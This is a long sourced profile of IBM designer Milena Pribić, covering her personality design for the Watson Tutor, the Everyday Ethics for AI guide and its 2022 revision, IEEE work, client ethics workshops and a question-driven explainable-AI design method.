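# Milena Pribić: AI ethics and design work at IBM

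## From the music industry to designing an AI tutor, up to 2018

Milena Pribić is a designer at IBM in Austin, Texas, who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. She co-wrote *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, the company's guide for designers and developers, and represents designers to its AI Ethics Board. She became interested in the subject in 2017, while shaping the character of a chat-based tutor for college students. The students liked it, and she began to wonder whether they understood what they were talking to. The tutor was on the market only briefly, but much of her later work goes back to that experience.

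IBM Design is the company's in-house design organisation. Adam Cutler, one of its founding members, was responsible for building its main studio in Austin and the studio's working culture, including IBM's version of "design thinking", according to a 2018 conference biography, O'Reilly's *Adam Cutler*. IBM's Watson began as the computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. IBM then put the name on a range of AI services and looked for uses for them, including in education.

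Pribić had no classical training in design or technology. Answering questions on Reddit in 2021 as mpribic, she said she had degrees in urban studies and writing and had worked in the music industry before starting at IBM as a developer. She later moved into design with help from managers she called incredible, and had never expected to end up at so large a company. In a 2020 interview in All Tech Is Human's *CHANGEMAKERS*, the interviewer said she had joined IBM five years earlier, in about 2015, as a product designer. She corrected the job to developer but did not dispute the date.

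Pribić did not say where she took her degrees when she answered questions on Reddit, and her speaker biographies on the sites of the Interaction Design Association (IxDA), Rosenfeld Media and ConveyUX do not name a university. The biographies do give her job title, which changed about every two years. The earliest job title in the table comes from "Kernels of Truth", a talk she gave in Seattle in 2017.

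| Title at IBM | Years | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| UX Designer (UX is short for user experience) | 2017 | "Kernels of Truth", Seattle talk, 2017 |
| Advisory Designer | 2019 to 2021 | Include the All Tech Is Human interview, 2020, and the mpribic session, 2021 |
| Senior Designer | 2022 to 2023 | Include the IxDA biography for its 2023 conference |
| Design Principal | By late 2024 | Rosenfeld Media biography, undated, online by December 2024 |

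### How Watson Tutor worked

The UX job was in Watson Education, the part of IBM that applied Watson to teaching. Campus Technology's *Pearson to Add Watson Smarts to Online Courseware* (October 2016) covered IBM's partnership with the publisher Pearson. Satya Nitta, an IBM researcher, led the work. In a July 2017 interview, EDUCAUSE Review's *4 FAQs About Watson as Tutor*, he called an intelligent tutoring system the initiative's signature project. Colleges, including Mercy College in New York, tried out prototypes.

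Watson Tutor was built into Pearson's online textbooks to help students revise. It began with a main question about the reading. The student typed an answer in ordinary words, and the tutor briefly assessed it, then asked hint questions until the answer improved. Students could also interrupt with their own questions. Pribić described the same flow of main question, hint and student question in her Seattle talk.

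Watson Tutor used two pieces of software to read what the student typed. The first sorted each message into one of about 25 kinds, such as an answer, a question, a request for a hint, a greeting, a sign of boredom or an insult. The second compared each answer with a reference answer and graded it correct, partially correct or incorrect. The tutor then chose its next move based on a running estimate of the student's mastery. *Development and Deployment of a Large-Scale Dialog-based Intelligent Tutoring System* (Afzal, Dhamecha and colleagues, 2019) describes this strategy as rule-based. Unlike a present-day chatbot, which composes its own sentences, Watson Tutor drew mostly on material that people had prepared. This included around 600 questions for each textbook, according to *Developing a Large-scale Feedback System to Train Dialogue-based Tutors using Student Annotations* (D'Helon, Kasireddy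 and colleagues).

That gave a designer plenty to decide, because people who choose the wording in advance can also choose what sort of character it conveys.

### Designing the personality

Pribić was in charge of what she calls machine personality, the consistent character a conversational system shows through its wording. She said on Reddit that her job was to make the tutor engaging enough that students would get their studying done with it. She recalled that before she arrived, students were mostly "trolling" it.

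In the Seattle talk, she distinguished voice, the character that stays the same throughout, from tone, which changes with the situation. A good teacher, for example, sounds different after a student's third wrong answer than after a first right one. She gave the tutor four tenets to keep its voice consistent: it should be personable, motivating, genuine and adaptable.

In their paper, Afzal and colleagues list three ways of telling a student that an answer is wrong. The bluntest, "That's incorrect!", is a reprimand. The next is softened with "seems", and the mildest, "That does not match with what I have", leaves open the possibility that the tutor's own information is wrong. The team varied such lines according to the student's ability and used punctuation to suggest enthusiasm. After trials, it revised the tone to be "more motivating, less pedantic, personable and more transparent". Two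 of these qualities were among Pribić's four tenets. Transparency was not, but it later became her main concern.

One of her examples in Seattle showed the tutor failing by rejecting a student's nearly correct answer. When the student objects, the tutor replies by admitting its limits rather than repeating that the answer is wrong.

The tutor often marked partially correct answers as incorrect, and this short piece of writing had to compensate for that. Afzal and colleagues compared the tutor's grades with those of two human experts on 1,065 student responses. The tutor marked as incorrect 44.7% of the answers that the first expert judged partially correct, and 33.6% of those that the second expert did.

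The experts also disagreed with each other. The second expert marked as incorrect 67% of the answers that the first had called partially correct, which makes the second expert harsher than the software. On one set of training data, experts disagreed on half of the answers marked partially correct. This strengthens the case for Pribić's approach. If two specialists can't agree on which answers are partially correct, better software will not remove the problem, and a tutor that sounds certain about such answers misleads the student about how reliable the grade is.

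An apology doesn't change the grade, but her colleagues were working on a way to do that. D'Helon and colleagues built a system that let students attach a ready-made comment to the tutor's reply, such as "My answer is entirely correct" or, when the tutor had failed to recognise an answer as one, "That was my answer". Other students or instructors then reviewed the complaint, and if at least four out of five agreed, the software retrained itself on the disputed answer.

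In January 2019 Pribić and eight IBM colleagues published an account of the personality work, *The personality of AI systems in education* (Afzal, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019), in the journal *Childhood Education*. It explains that the designers studied the qualities of effective human tutors for inspiration. Its central claim is that personality is key to how engaged and satisfied students are. Its abstract describes a design process and does not quantify the claim.

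The closest measurements are in the technical papers, and they don't isolate the effect of the tutor's personality. Afzal and colleagues ran two trials seven months apart, with 39 students and then 102, and survey ratings rose on several items from the first to the second. They credit improvements to the content, classification and dialogue, all made in the same period. In a small pilot survey by D'Helon and colleagues, between 50 and 60 percent of students agreed that the tutor had understood them, and a similar share agreed that the session resembled a successful one with a human. Pribić's own evidence is that she saw students warm to the tutor soon after its wording changed. Her account is believable, and she was well placed to notice, but it is one designer's recollection, and much else about the product was changing at the time.

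### What became of the tutor

Pearson put Watson Tutor on sale in three titles in August 2018. According to Afzal and colleagues, over 2,000 students at more than 200 institutions used it that autumn to study sociology, communications and American government. *Interactive Learning in a Conversational Intelligent Tutoring System Using Student Feedback* (2019), an IBM Watson Education conference paper, reports that more than half of the students surveyed said the tutor helped them understand the material more than reading alone.

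The first season was much smaller than IBM had hoped. Earlier in 2018, D'Helon and colleagues expected ten textbooks at launch, several of them in psychology, and tens of thousands of students.

Nitta's later account is much harsher. *A Cautionary AI tale* (Toppo, 2024) reports that IBM spent more than $100 million and assigned 130 technologists to the project, and that by 2017 it was "essentially dead". Some students chatted with the tutor, but others typed "IDK" ("I don't know"), and even the willing ones wrote shorter and shorter answers. Nitta's team saw usage time fall and found little or no effect on learning. He concluded that they had missed engagement, which he considers central to all learning. Kristen DiCerbo, who worked on the project from Pearson's side for more than a year, told Toppo that the tutor broke down whenever a student asked an unexpected question, and that she always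 hoped the next version would be better.

When Nitta says the project was dead in 2017, he is probably talking about something larger than the product that was on sale in 2018. He had wanted a tutor for every child in every subject, and had warned IBM's leadership that it would take 25 years. In Fast Company Middle East's *Years before ChatGPT, one of the creators of IBM's Watson*, he counts a 2018 Pearson chatbot among the "small-scale attempts" that came out of the work. This modest study aid outlasted the larger project, at least for a while.

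The published trials do little to contradict him on learning. Afzal and colleagues report that the tutor's estimate of a student's mastery correlated with scores on a later test at 0.53. This shows that the estimate was measuring something real, but not that students learned more than they would have without the tutor, and the paper makes no such comparison. Subject experts who read 236 transcripts rated the conversation effective 70% of the time and the feedback appropriate 66% of the time. Those ratings are respectable for the period, though about a third of the feedback fell short.

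Nitta and Pribić seem to disagree about engagement. She remembers students forming a bond with the tutor, and he remembers them drifting away. Both could be right, because she was watching how students spoke to the tutor and about it, while he was watching how long they stayed. People can grow fond of a chatbot in the first week and stop using it by the fifth. A good personality may have been enough to stop the trolling but not enough to keep anyone studying through a semester.

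Nitta also has a stake in the argument. He left IBM and co-founded Merlyn Mind (2024), a company that sells AI assistants for teachers and has publicised his view that full AI tutors can't work. His report on Watson is first-hand and goes against his own interest, since he takes nearly all the blame. His forecast that flying cars will arrive before AI tutors deserves less weight. DiCerbo, who shared his disappointment with Watson, changed her mind about what was possible when she tried an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, though she still doesn't regard the resulting product as a full-time tutor.

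### From welcoming attachment to questioning it

In Seattle in 2017, Pribić treated the students' attachment as a good sign that the tutor's personality was working. People around the project commonly saw it as an achievement for a tutor to pass for a person. The year before, in the Campus Technology report, Nitta had described an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a Watson-based teaching assistant called "Jill Watson" answered students' questions. Nobody told the students it was software, because the experiment was meant to test whether they would notice.

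By 2020 Pribić's account had changed. She told All Tech Is Human that small improvements in the tutor's voice and tone had "drastically altered" how students saw it, and that they began to refer to it as if it were a real person. "I just had a moment of… is this normal?" she said. She wondered whether the students knew that they were the ones in control. A year later, she wrote on Reddit that in a few cases students had thought the tutor was human. She had wanted them to know it was an AI because dealing with one is "still inherently different than interacting with a human".

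She dates these doubts to the period when she was designing the tutor, so they may have been forming when she gave the Seattle talk. In the public record, though, the enthusiasm comes first and the worry later, and people do simplify their own turning points in hindsight. The two are still connected, because a tutor that acknowledges its limits after a bad grade is already being honest about what it can do. She later extended that honesty to what the tutor is.

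In the conference paper from Watson Education, Pribić's colleagues said that students "often anthropomorphized" the tutor (treated it as a person), and that the team wrote its personality to suit. In Pribić's account, the personality came first and the attachment followed. If students will treat any chatty program as a person, designers mostly need to tell them plainly what it is. But if the tutor's wording causes the attachment, designers are responsible for how strong it gets, and a line saying "I am an AI" may not undo it.

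Watson Tutor isn't enough to settle this, because the wording and the students' beliefs changed together. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) was designed to separate them by keeping the tutoring fixed and changing only what students believed. Students learning to explain Python code had two text sessions, one with a tutor they believed was human and one with a tutor they believed was an AI. The same human tutor gave the feedback in both.

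Pribić thought designers who ran into the same problem she had should have a document to consult and cite. She and her colleagues wrote one in 2018, without waiting for a result of that kind.

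## The Everyday Ethics guide and its revision, 2018 to 2022

The first edition of Everyday Ethics came out in September 2018, a month after Pearson put Watson Tutor on sale. Its inspiration was *Ethically Aligned Design*, the engineering association IEEE's guidance on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. In 2020 Pribić told All Tech Is Human that she and her colleagues wanted "a digestible version of that in our own voice".

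The IEEE guidance needed shortening. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 sets of AI guidelines and counted their words. IEEE's 2016 draft had about 41,000 words and its 2019 edition had 108,000, while IBM's guide had 4,488.

### Who made it

Adam Cutler, Pribić and Lawrence Humphrey, three designers in the group IBM Design for AI, signed the first edition. IBM's website has a Korean version of the September 2018 text, *인공지능을 위한 일상의 윤리* (Cutler, Pribić and Humphrey, 2018), which gives Pribić's title as "designer". The three thanked Francesca Rossi, Anna Sekaran and Jim Spohrer at IBM, the illustrator Zack Causey, and Mike Monteiro, who co-founded the design firm Mule Design.

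Neither edition has credits for individual chapters, so Pribić's share of the text is unknown. The *Explainability* chapter in IBM's English web version includes a line that sounds like her, that users "should always be aware that they are interacting with an AI", which is what she had wanted for the tutor's students. The Korean text lacks this line, so either someone added it after September 2018 or the translator dropped it. Any of the three could have written it.

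Cutler, an IBM Distinguished Designer, was the most senior of the three. In a conference talk that month, *Forming meaningful relationships between human and machine* (Cutler, 2018), he argued that AI calls for designing relationships instead of user interfaces. He pointed out that people already form relationships with their cars and phones, and that a machine that can hold a conversation gives them much more basis for one.

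IBM's *Fundamentals*, an undated page from his group, develops the idea using a model from the communication researcher Mark Knapp, in which two people move from first impressions through five stages to a lasting bond. It defines trust as a user's willingness "to invest in an emotional bond with the system" and recommends deciding on the system's tone and personality first so that it can endear itself to people.

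That is in tension with Pribić's unease about students who had grown attached to her tutor. *Fundamentals* also recommends interaction that flows "unobtrusively", which fits poorly with the guide's line "Imperceptible AI is not ethical AI". This isn't quite a contradiction, because a product can win affection and still be open about being a machine. But the guide covers only the openness, and no chapter deals with how much attachment is too much, which was half of what had bothered her.

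Rossi, a research scientist and IBM's global leader for AI ethics, worked closely with the designers to narrow the topics to the ones they thought most pressing. She has co-chaired the company's AI Ethics Board since 2019, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. She dislikes the phrase "ethical AI". "Technology is not ethical or unethical, it's the whole ecosystem around it", she told Baram (2021) in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*. The guide's first edition used the phrase freely. By 2022 the guide mostly used "trustworthy" instead of "ethical", though whether Rossi asked for the change is not on record.

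### Five areas, one layout

The guide has five chapters. Its web version, IBM's *Everyday ethics for AI*, calls their subjects "focal areas". The 2022 edition kept all five but renamed them.

| Focal area, 2018 | Principle | Practice, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Designers and developers are responsible for a system's design, decisions and outcomes | Consider outcomes |
| Value alignment | The design should fit the norms and values of the people who use it | Align with norms and values |
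| Explainability | People should easily notice the system's decision process and understand it | Ensure explainability |
| Fairness | The design must minimise bias and promote inclusive representation | Minimize bias and improve inclusivity |
| User data rights | The design must protect users' data and preserve their power over it | Protect user data |

Each chapter opens with its principle and a short justification, followed by recommended actions, points to consider, questions for the team, and an episode from a running example about a hotel. The recommended actions in the *Accountability* chapter include keeping detailed records of design decisions and finding out where the company's responsibility for its software ends. The questions for the team include whether the AI will decide on its own, feed into a person's decision, or do some of both, and whether newcomers to the project will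 be able to understand the records.

The points to consider in IBM's guide are mostly warnings. A good one in the *Value alignment* chapter describes a political news feed that is tailored to each reader with kind intentions but leaves them with a partial picture of the world. The same chapter has probably the best question in the guide, "Which group's values are expressed by our AI and why?", because a team can't answer it without noticing that it made a choice.

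The fairness chapter also includes a two-page glossary of fifteen cognitive biases, such as confirmation bias and the sunk cost fallacy. These faults in a team's own thinking are worth knowing about, but a team free of all fifteen could still inherit skewed data, as the hotel's designers do.

### The hotel assistant

The 2022 edition, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Cutler and Pribić, 2022), follows an example project team through all five practices. In the example, a hotel chain wants a voice assistant in its rooms that can introduce the room in the guest's language, control its facilities and pass requests to staff.

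The team begins by interviewing guests face to face about what they want. It takes responsibility when the assistant fails a guest, and it sets up a feedback loop so that the assistant can learn guests' preferences. Guests can turn the assistant off at any time during their stay.

The second chapter covers the microphone. A voice assistant has to listen all the time for the word that activates it. The team explains this to guests, and every five seconds the software deletes the audio it has collected while waiting for that word. Because the chain operates around the world, the team also consults linguists about languages and local customs.

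The hotel then gives the team data about its guests. The team builds a version of the assistant with that data, finds that the data made it biased, and starts over, retraining it on a larger and more diverse set. The team also assures the hotel's management that nobody will combine guests' race or gender with their use of the assistant to market to some groups or exclude others.

Under explainability, guests must opt in before they use the assistant, a requirement that Everyday Ethics traces to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. If the assistant recommends somewhere to visit, a guest can ask why and what data it used. Under data protection, the consent agreement makes clear that the hotel does not own guests' data and that guests can purge it at any time, even after they leave. At checkout, they get a summary of what the assistant learned about them and can tell the hotel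 to remove that information.

One strength of the example is that it turns a principle into a feature that somebody has to design, build and test, in this case a summary at checkout. "Preserve users' power over their data" is easy to agree with and forget on its own. A team could copy half of these ideas into its own plans in an afternoon.

The example is less developed where the guide's ideas conflict. One guest opts in, but a second person may be in the room, and the microphone picks up both. Deleting a guest's record at checkout may also be incomplete because of the feedback loop described in the first chapter. If the system has already learned from that guest, erasing the record doesn't necessarily undo the learning. Cutler and Pribić address neither problem. They also don't explain why the interval, the only figure in the example, is five seconds.

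### What changed by 2022

Humphrey's name does not appear in the 2022 edition. Cutler and Pribić, by then a senior designer, appear as the contacts from IBM Design for AI, and the acknowledgements list Rossi and the designers Noah Treviño and Almas Ahmed.

The early principles mostly described how AI should be designed. The 2022 chapter titles instead tell people what to do, such as "Take accountability for the outcomes of your AI system", followed by "no matter your role". This fits what Pribić had told All Tech Is Human two years earlier, that the team had written the guide for designers and developers and realised along the way that it would be useful in any job. She also described the effort as "behavior change for practitioners".

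The revision also tied the guide to IBM's five "pillars" of trustworthy AI, which are explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. IBM Research had published free software or documentation tools to go with them, and the guide now recommended one for each:

- AI Explainability 360, a set of techniques for explaining a model's output, with advice on choosing among them
- AI Fairness 360, which checks data and models for unwanted bias and helps to reduce it
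- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for testing and defending models against deliberate attacks
- AI FactSheets 360, which works like a nutrition label for an AI model or service
- AI Privacy 360, for assessing privacy risks and what reducing them costs in accuracy

The 2018 edition had already mentioned IBM Research's proposal that suppliers of AI services voluntarily publish factsheets. The other tools were new to the guide, as was most of the material on robustness. These additions make the guide more useful to a developer who has found a problem and needs to address it. But the chapters on accountability and value alignment, which cover who is responsible for a system and whose values it follows, have no pillar of their own and no toolkit.

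Some of the smaller edits are improvements. In the early fairness chapter on IBM's site, the hotel team responds to the biased data by training the same model further on a better set. In the 2022 version the team starts over, which is safer because further training can leave in place some of what the model learned from the bad data.

Other edits weakened the guide. The early explainability chapter quoted IBM's own policy on data, which said that companies had to be able to explain what went into an algorithm's recommendation, and that if they couldn't, "their systems shouldn't be on the market". This was the closest either edition came to setting a condition for release, though it was hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, where Everyday Ethics accepts that users of financial investment algorithms may never see the full decision process. The 2022 edition replaces the quotation with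 a newer IBM statement, which says that systems with "potentially significant implications for individuals" should be able to explain how they reached a conclusion but sets no penalty for those that can't.

The value alignment chapter also lost its quotation, an IEEE passage about teaching machines a community's norms that ended "But whose norms?" The replacement is a corporate statement that "IBM is the partner that businesses need right now", which is odd in a chapter about being sensitive to values other than your own. The bias chapter, by contrast, replaced an IBM quotation about AI holding the keys to reducing bias with a more sober one from Reva Schwartz of NIST, the US standards agency.

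### A good discussion and no veto

Neither edition sets a threshold for acceptable bias. The hotel team finds "a degree of algorithmic bias" in its model, but the guide doesn't explain how to measure it or how much would be tolerable. *Everyday Ethics* says that the right criteria depend on the industry and the use, and that individuals and groups will have to define them further. That is reasonable, because a level of error that is harmless in a hotel concierge could be ruinous in a system that approves loans. But the guide could still have recommended that every team write down its own limit before launch.

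The missing veto is harder to defend, because it has nothing to do with the industry. In the 2018 version of the hotel story, the team learns from management that diversity and inclusiveness matter to the hotel, so it rules out marketing by race or gender. If management had replied that revenue mattered more, the team would have had its records and a list of thoughtful questions, but nobody with the authority to stop the release. The guide contains many requirements, including an instruction to forbid the use of another company's data without permission, but it doesn't name a person to enforce them.

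Hagendorff's 2019 comparison of guidelines, which grew to 22 in the published version, includes Everyday Ethics. He found no notes on technical implementation in it, and his answer to whether such documents generally affect decisions was "No, most often not". He argued that ethics has no means of enforcing its demands and that company guidelines help persuade legislators that the industry can govern itself.

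He did not read this guide closely. He labelled it a "short list of keywords", as he did Microsoft's 75-word principles, but it was sixty times as long and consisted mostly of actions and questions. It deserved its own category. His complaint about enforcement still stands. His complaint about technical detail was fair in 2019, but the toolkits have since addressed much of it.

Hagendorff cites an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, who gave software-related ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Some had first seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, but this made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario. Pribić doesn't claim that reading a document changes behaviour, which is the idea this result counts against. "You can't just read the guide and check it off the list," she told All Tech Is Human.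 She said that she and her colleagues had always called it a first step, written for group discussion and meant to avoid "feeling like a checklist", and that the thinking had to become a daily practice, "like muscle memory".

The available evidence does not show whether the discussions work. Neither edition reports a trial or a survey of teams that used the guide. When the interviewer asked what the guide had changed inside IBM, Pribić described a growing community of designers and said she had watched individuals realise the gravity of their responsibility. She named no product that a team had altered or held back. She also said that some of the guide's first supporters were already doing this kind of work. Starting with them was a sensible way to build a movement inside a large company, but it makes the guide's own effect very hard to identify.

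In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that most treated ethics as technical work for individual specialists. The toolkits that did call for reflection or team discussion did not explain how this would change the organisation, or help workers deal with more powerful executives. The sample included AI Fairness 360 but not Everyday Ethics.

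The guide does better than that sample on some counts. It is aimed at designers as much as programmers, and in the hotel story researchers go out to talk to the people affected. But it has the same gap on power. Its advice to bring in policymakers and academics "whenever possible" leaves out who would pay for their time, or what happens if they object. Pribić's reply answers the charge that the guide is a box-ticking exercise, but not the criticism about power, because a team with excellent habits can still be overruled by its managers.

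Dasha Simons, a design student at Delft who worked with IBM's Benelux branch, reached a related conclusion about the whole field in her thesis, *Design for fairness in AI* (2019), finished seven months after the guide appeared. She called it "alarming" that nobody was translating ethics into the daily work of AI teams, and thought teams needed an "ethical coach" to run workshops with them. Pribić's 2020 account of her job, which included bringing teams together for critiques and pulling in researchers with ethical expertise, sounds somewhat like that role, so the guide may have worked best when she was there with the teams.

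### Who picked it up

Other organisations noticed the guide early. The overview of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the document that had inspired the guide, includes a passage from Everyday Ethics among its endorsements. A later IEEE paper for businesses repeats the guide's advice that designers and developers should "never work in a vacuum". Intercom's podcast page *IBM's Arin Bhowmick on designing ethical AI* credits the guide to Bhowmick, then IBM's chief design officer, "and his team". IBM's designers reported up to him, but his name is in neither edition, and the page does not mention Cutler, Pribić or Humphrey in connection with the guide.

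The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also lists the guide in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The entry, *IBM Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, uses the early edition's wording and carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. It has no use cases, the section where people who have tried a tool can describe what happened. All this suggests that people found the guide worth quoting or cataloguing, but it doesn't show that anyone built a different product because of it.

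In May 2026, a university library in Vietnam added IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) to its catalogue. IBM hosts the 2022 edition on its website. In the summer of 2026, it also still had early chapters online, including *User data rights* and the explainability chapter, which has a line about keeping unexplainable systems off the market.

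## Methods for product teams and businesses, 2019 to 2021

Pribić and her colleagues wrote Everyday Ethics for designers and developers, who often can't change how their company works. Between 2019 and 2021 she also worked on methods for whole teams and businesses. She co-chaired an IEEE committee, ran workshops for IBM's clients and helped develop a way to design explanations for AI systems.

### The IEEE paper for businesses

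The committee's first paper came out on 6 April 2020, according to IEEE (2020). IEEE's *A Call to Action for Businesses Using AI* lists Adam Cutler and Pribić as the committee's co-chairs. Other members worked at Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, LEGO and BP, though they all took part as individuals.

Much of the paper is a business case. It cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 34% of consumers said they would stop dealing with a company if its AI caused an ethical problem. People who say in surveys that they will leave a company often stay. Several of the paper's other figures also come from consultancies. Pribić's statement in the paper is "We want to design healthy relationships with our users."

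The most practical part is a readiness framework, in which a company rates itself as lagging, basic, advanced or leading on each of four aspects. The table describes the lagging and leading levels.

| Aspect | Lagging | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| Training, support and people | Employees have to find their own resources on AI ethics | Ethics is part of every role and of the induction of new staff |
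| Leadership | Leaders recognise AI ethics but don't prioritise it | Leaders champion it |
| Metrics | No clear measures beyond general talk of principles | Teams set goals for users' trust, adjust to constant feedback and tie the results to revenue |
| Effect on the organisation | Isolated efforts that don't visibly change the company | Products change direction, and so do relationships with users |

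The scale deals with power more directly than Everyday Ethics did. Towards the top, a company rewards ethical behaviour and attaches consequences to unethical behaviour. To reach the top, it must also change its products, because good discussions alone are not enough.

Companies grade themselves, and the framework has no scoring rule and doesn't require evidence. The metrics row mixes unlike items, including differential privacy (a mathematical technique for protecting individuals in a data set) and a reference to the public catalogue of software security flaws. Tying trust to revenue gives managers a reason to care about it, but mainly about the kinds of trust that increase revenue.

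Parts of the paper seem to come from IBM's guide, Everyday Ethics. The paper quotes the guide by name once, and elsewhere repeats several of its sentences with small changes and no credit. Both IBM and the committee warn that ethical decision-making is not "just another form of technical problem solving" and criticise a "tech-centric focus". Another shared sentence, about "ethical, human-centric AI", appears in quotation marks in IBM's *AI design ethics overview*, so it may have an outside source. The overlap is unsurprising because Cutler and Pribić worked on both documents, but it makes the IEEE paper poor evidence of independent interest in the guide.

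On Reddit in 2021, mpribic said she was working with IEEE on "well-being metrics for AI" and hoped to make designers more comfortable using them. A paper on that subject later appeared in the committee's series, and ANSI announced it in August 2023 in *IEEE Publishes Paper Prioritizing People and Planet*. The work she mentioned probably went into this paper, but her part in it is unconfirmed. The paper recommends that companies define "responsible" at the outset and judge themselves by more than financial indicators. According to *Unveiling a Sustainable Future*, a summary from the Brussels AI institute FARI, measurement should begin with employees' well-being. IEEE also has a separate standard on AI and well-being, which *IEEE 7010* (2020) reviews.

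### Workshops with clients

When Pribić worked with IBM's clients, she often ran Team Essentials for AI, a set of exercises with an online course. According to IBM's *Intent*, a post by one of the company's Distinguished Designers, IBM made it because most of its AI teams had one or two experts, and their colleagues often knew too little about AI to be creative with it. *The intersection of Design and AI* (Zuliani, 2019) listed the course as nine lessons taking three hours.

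IBM's *Team essentials* divides the work into five areas. A team agrees on what the system is for, documents the data it could use, works out what it will need to teach the AI, brings its ideas "down to earth", and brainstorms the system's direct and indirect effects. The effects come last, when people may already be attached to their idea. Pribić used an ethics exercise called Layers of Effect in the session to set limits on the brainstorming.

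IBM's *Enterprise Design Thinking Toolkit* still offered the framework's five exercises as downloads in May 2026. IBM's *A practice built to last* listed the original course's badge as temporarily unavailable, but a newer course described in CareerCircle's *IBM SkillsBuild Team Essentials for Designing AI Solutions* teaches the same framework.

Another designer, Kat Zhou, created Layers of Effect as part of her Design Ethically method, which was piloted at IBM, according to WebExpo's *Intro to &lt;Design Ethically&gt;*. UXP2's *Layers of Effect* gives her definitions. Primary effects are intended and central to the product. Secondary effects are less obvious but still matter to the company's shareholders. Tertiary effects are unintended or unforeseen, and can be good or bad.

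Pribić used Facebook as her example on Reddit. Its primary effect would be keeping people in touch with their friends, and a secondary effect might be selling advertisers access to those people. She named "a heavy social/political influence on the whole world" as the tertiary effect.

Zhou's account, on the design site Marvel, also uses Facebook as an example, but it specifically attributes the spread of fake news to the algorithm. That is more useful to a product team than "political influence", which gives the team nothing to fix. If the cause is an algorithm that favours whatever holds people's attention, the team can change the algorithm.

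Facebook is also an easy case because what happened is now well known. But a client has to forecast effects that, by definition, its team did not intend or foresee, so the forecast depends heavily on who takes part.

In an IBM video transcribed in YouTube Library's *Cultivating Inclusive, Consent-Driven AI Ethics*, the presenter describes two further steps. The team first sorts the tertiary effects into potentially beneficial and potentially harmful ones. It then writes down its principles, identifies the rights they give the user, and plans how to protect those rights against each harm. Without such steps, the team could list its worries but leave the product unchanged.

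A Reddit user asked Pribić whether a client had ever declined her advice and come back after a bad outcome. She said the sessions had instead helped clients see the benefit of talking about ethics early. When clients worried about cost, she told them undoing mistakes later was "way more costly". This is plausible, especially if a system has learned from biased data, but she gave no figures and no example of a product that a client had changed.

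### Starting from users' questions

In the same session she mentioned "a question-based explainability exercise" that was "not ready for showtime yet", and linked to a working paper. The description fits the method that Liao, Pribić and colleagues proposed in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021). Q. Vera Liao was a researcher at IBM, and Pribić is the second of the five authors.

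By then researchers had published hundreds of algorithms for explaining AI systems, many of them meant for engineers checking their own models. Designers had to choose among these algorithms and turn the output into something useful to, for example, a doctor. One data scientist told the team that everyone talked about the same two techniques, LIME and SHAP. Liao and her colleagues proposed that designers start with the questions users ask and then choose techniques to answer them.

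They took the questions from *Questioning the AI* (2020), for which Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM who worked on 16 AI products. Only six of the 16 products explained individual decisions. One designer, who worked on supply-chain software, said users wanted such explanations because a quick phone call might help if a delivery was going to be late for some small reason, but nothing would help if the cause was bad weather.

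The researchers sorted questions into nine categories, based largely on what existing algorithms could answer, and checked them against the interviews. The designers supplied 170 questions from users, of which 124 fitted. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as too specific to one product and used 24 to extend the list. This is good coverage for a first attempt, but the users' questions are all second-hand because the researchers asked designers, not users, what users wanted to know.

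The 2021 paper matches each category with kinds of explanation.

| Category | What the user wants to know | A suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Global how | How does the model work overall? | Its main features or rules |
| Why | Why did this case get this prediction? | The features that mattered most, or similar cases with the same outcome |
| Why not | Why didn't it get a different one? | What would have to change, or typical cases with the other outcome |
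| What if | What happens if this detail changes? | The prediction after the change |
| How to be that | How could the prediction be different? | The features to change, or a nearly identical case with another outcome |
| How to still be this | What can change without affecting the prediction? | The range of values that keeps it the same |
| Performance | How good is the model, and where is it weak? | Accuracy, uncertainty and known limitations |
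| Data | What did the model learn from? | The data's source, size, coverage and possible biases |
| Output | What does the output mean? | Its scope and how to use it |

If a doctor asks why a model rated a patient as high-risk, LIME and SHAP each produce a list of features with weights. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's behaviour for similar records. SHAP takes the difference between the patient's score and the average score and divides it among the features in the record.

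If the doctor asks why the patient is not low-risk, those weights are only part of the answer. The guide suggests the Contrastive Explanation Method, which searches for a small set of changes that would move the patient into the low-risk group. It also suggests ProtoDash, which can pick out typical low-risk patients for comparison.

For "what if" questions, one of the guide's suggestions is a partial dependence plot, which varies one feature across many patients and shows how the average prediction changes. That average may not hold for the patient in question, so Google's What-If Tool, also in the guide, is often a better match because it lets users edit a single case and see the new prediction.

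### The hospital case

The process has four steps: elicit users' questions, analyse them, match them to techniques, then design and evaluate. Liao and colleagues developed it in workshops with 11 volunteers and got feedback from 10 more. In 2020 they tried it with a team building a system for a large hospital. The system used a neural network, trained mainly on claims from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, to predict adverse events such as unplanned hospital stays.

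The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, five from the hospital and four from the technology company. The team first asked how they judged patients' risk and how AI might help, and then what they would want to know about such a system. For each question they raised, the team also asked why they wanted to know and what a good answer would look like. The interviews produced 54 questions and 37 excerpts about intentions and expectations.

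To set priorities, the team counted the questions in each category. All nine participants asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four about performance. Counting questions gives more weight to people who ask many, and one participant with long experience of AI asked 12, more than a fifth of the total. This bias probably did little harm, because several people raised each of the four topics.

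The team analysed the 37 excerpts separately, since two people can ask the same question for different reasons. From these it drew five requirements. The system should help its users to:

- discover information about patients that isn't obvious
- find the most actionable next steps
- decide whether a patient needs more of their time
- judge whether a particular prediction is reliable
- feel more confident about using the system

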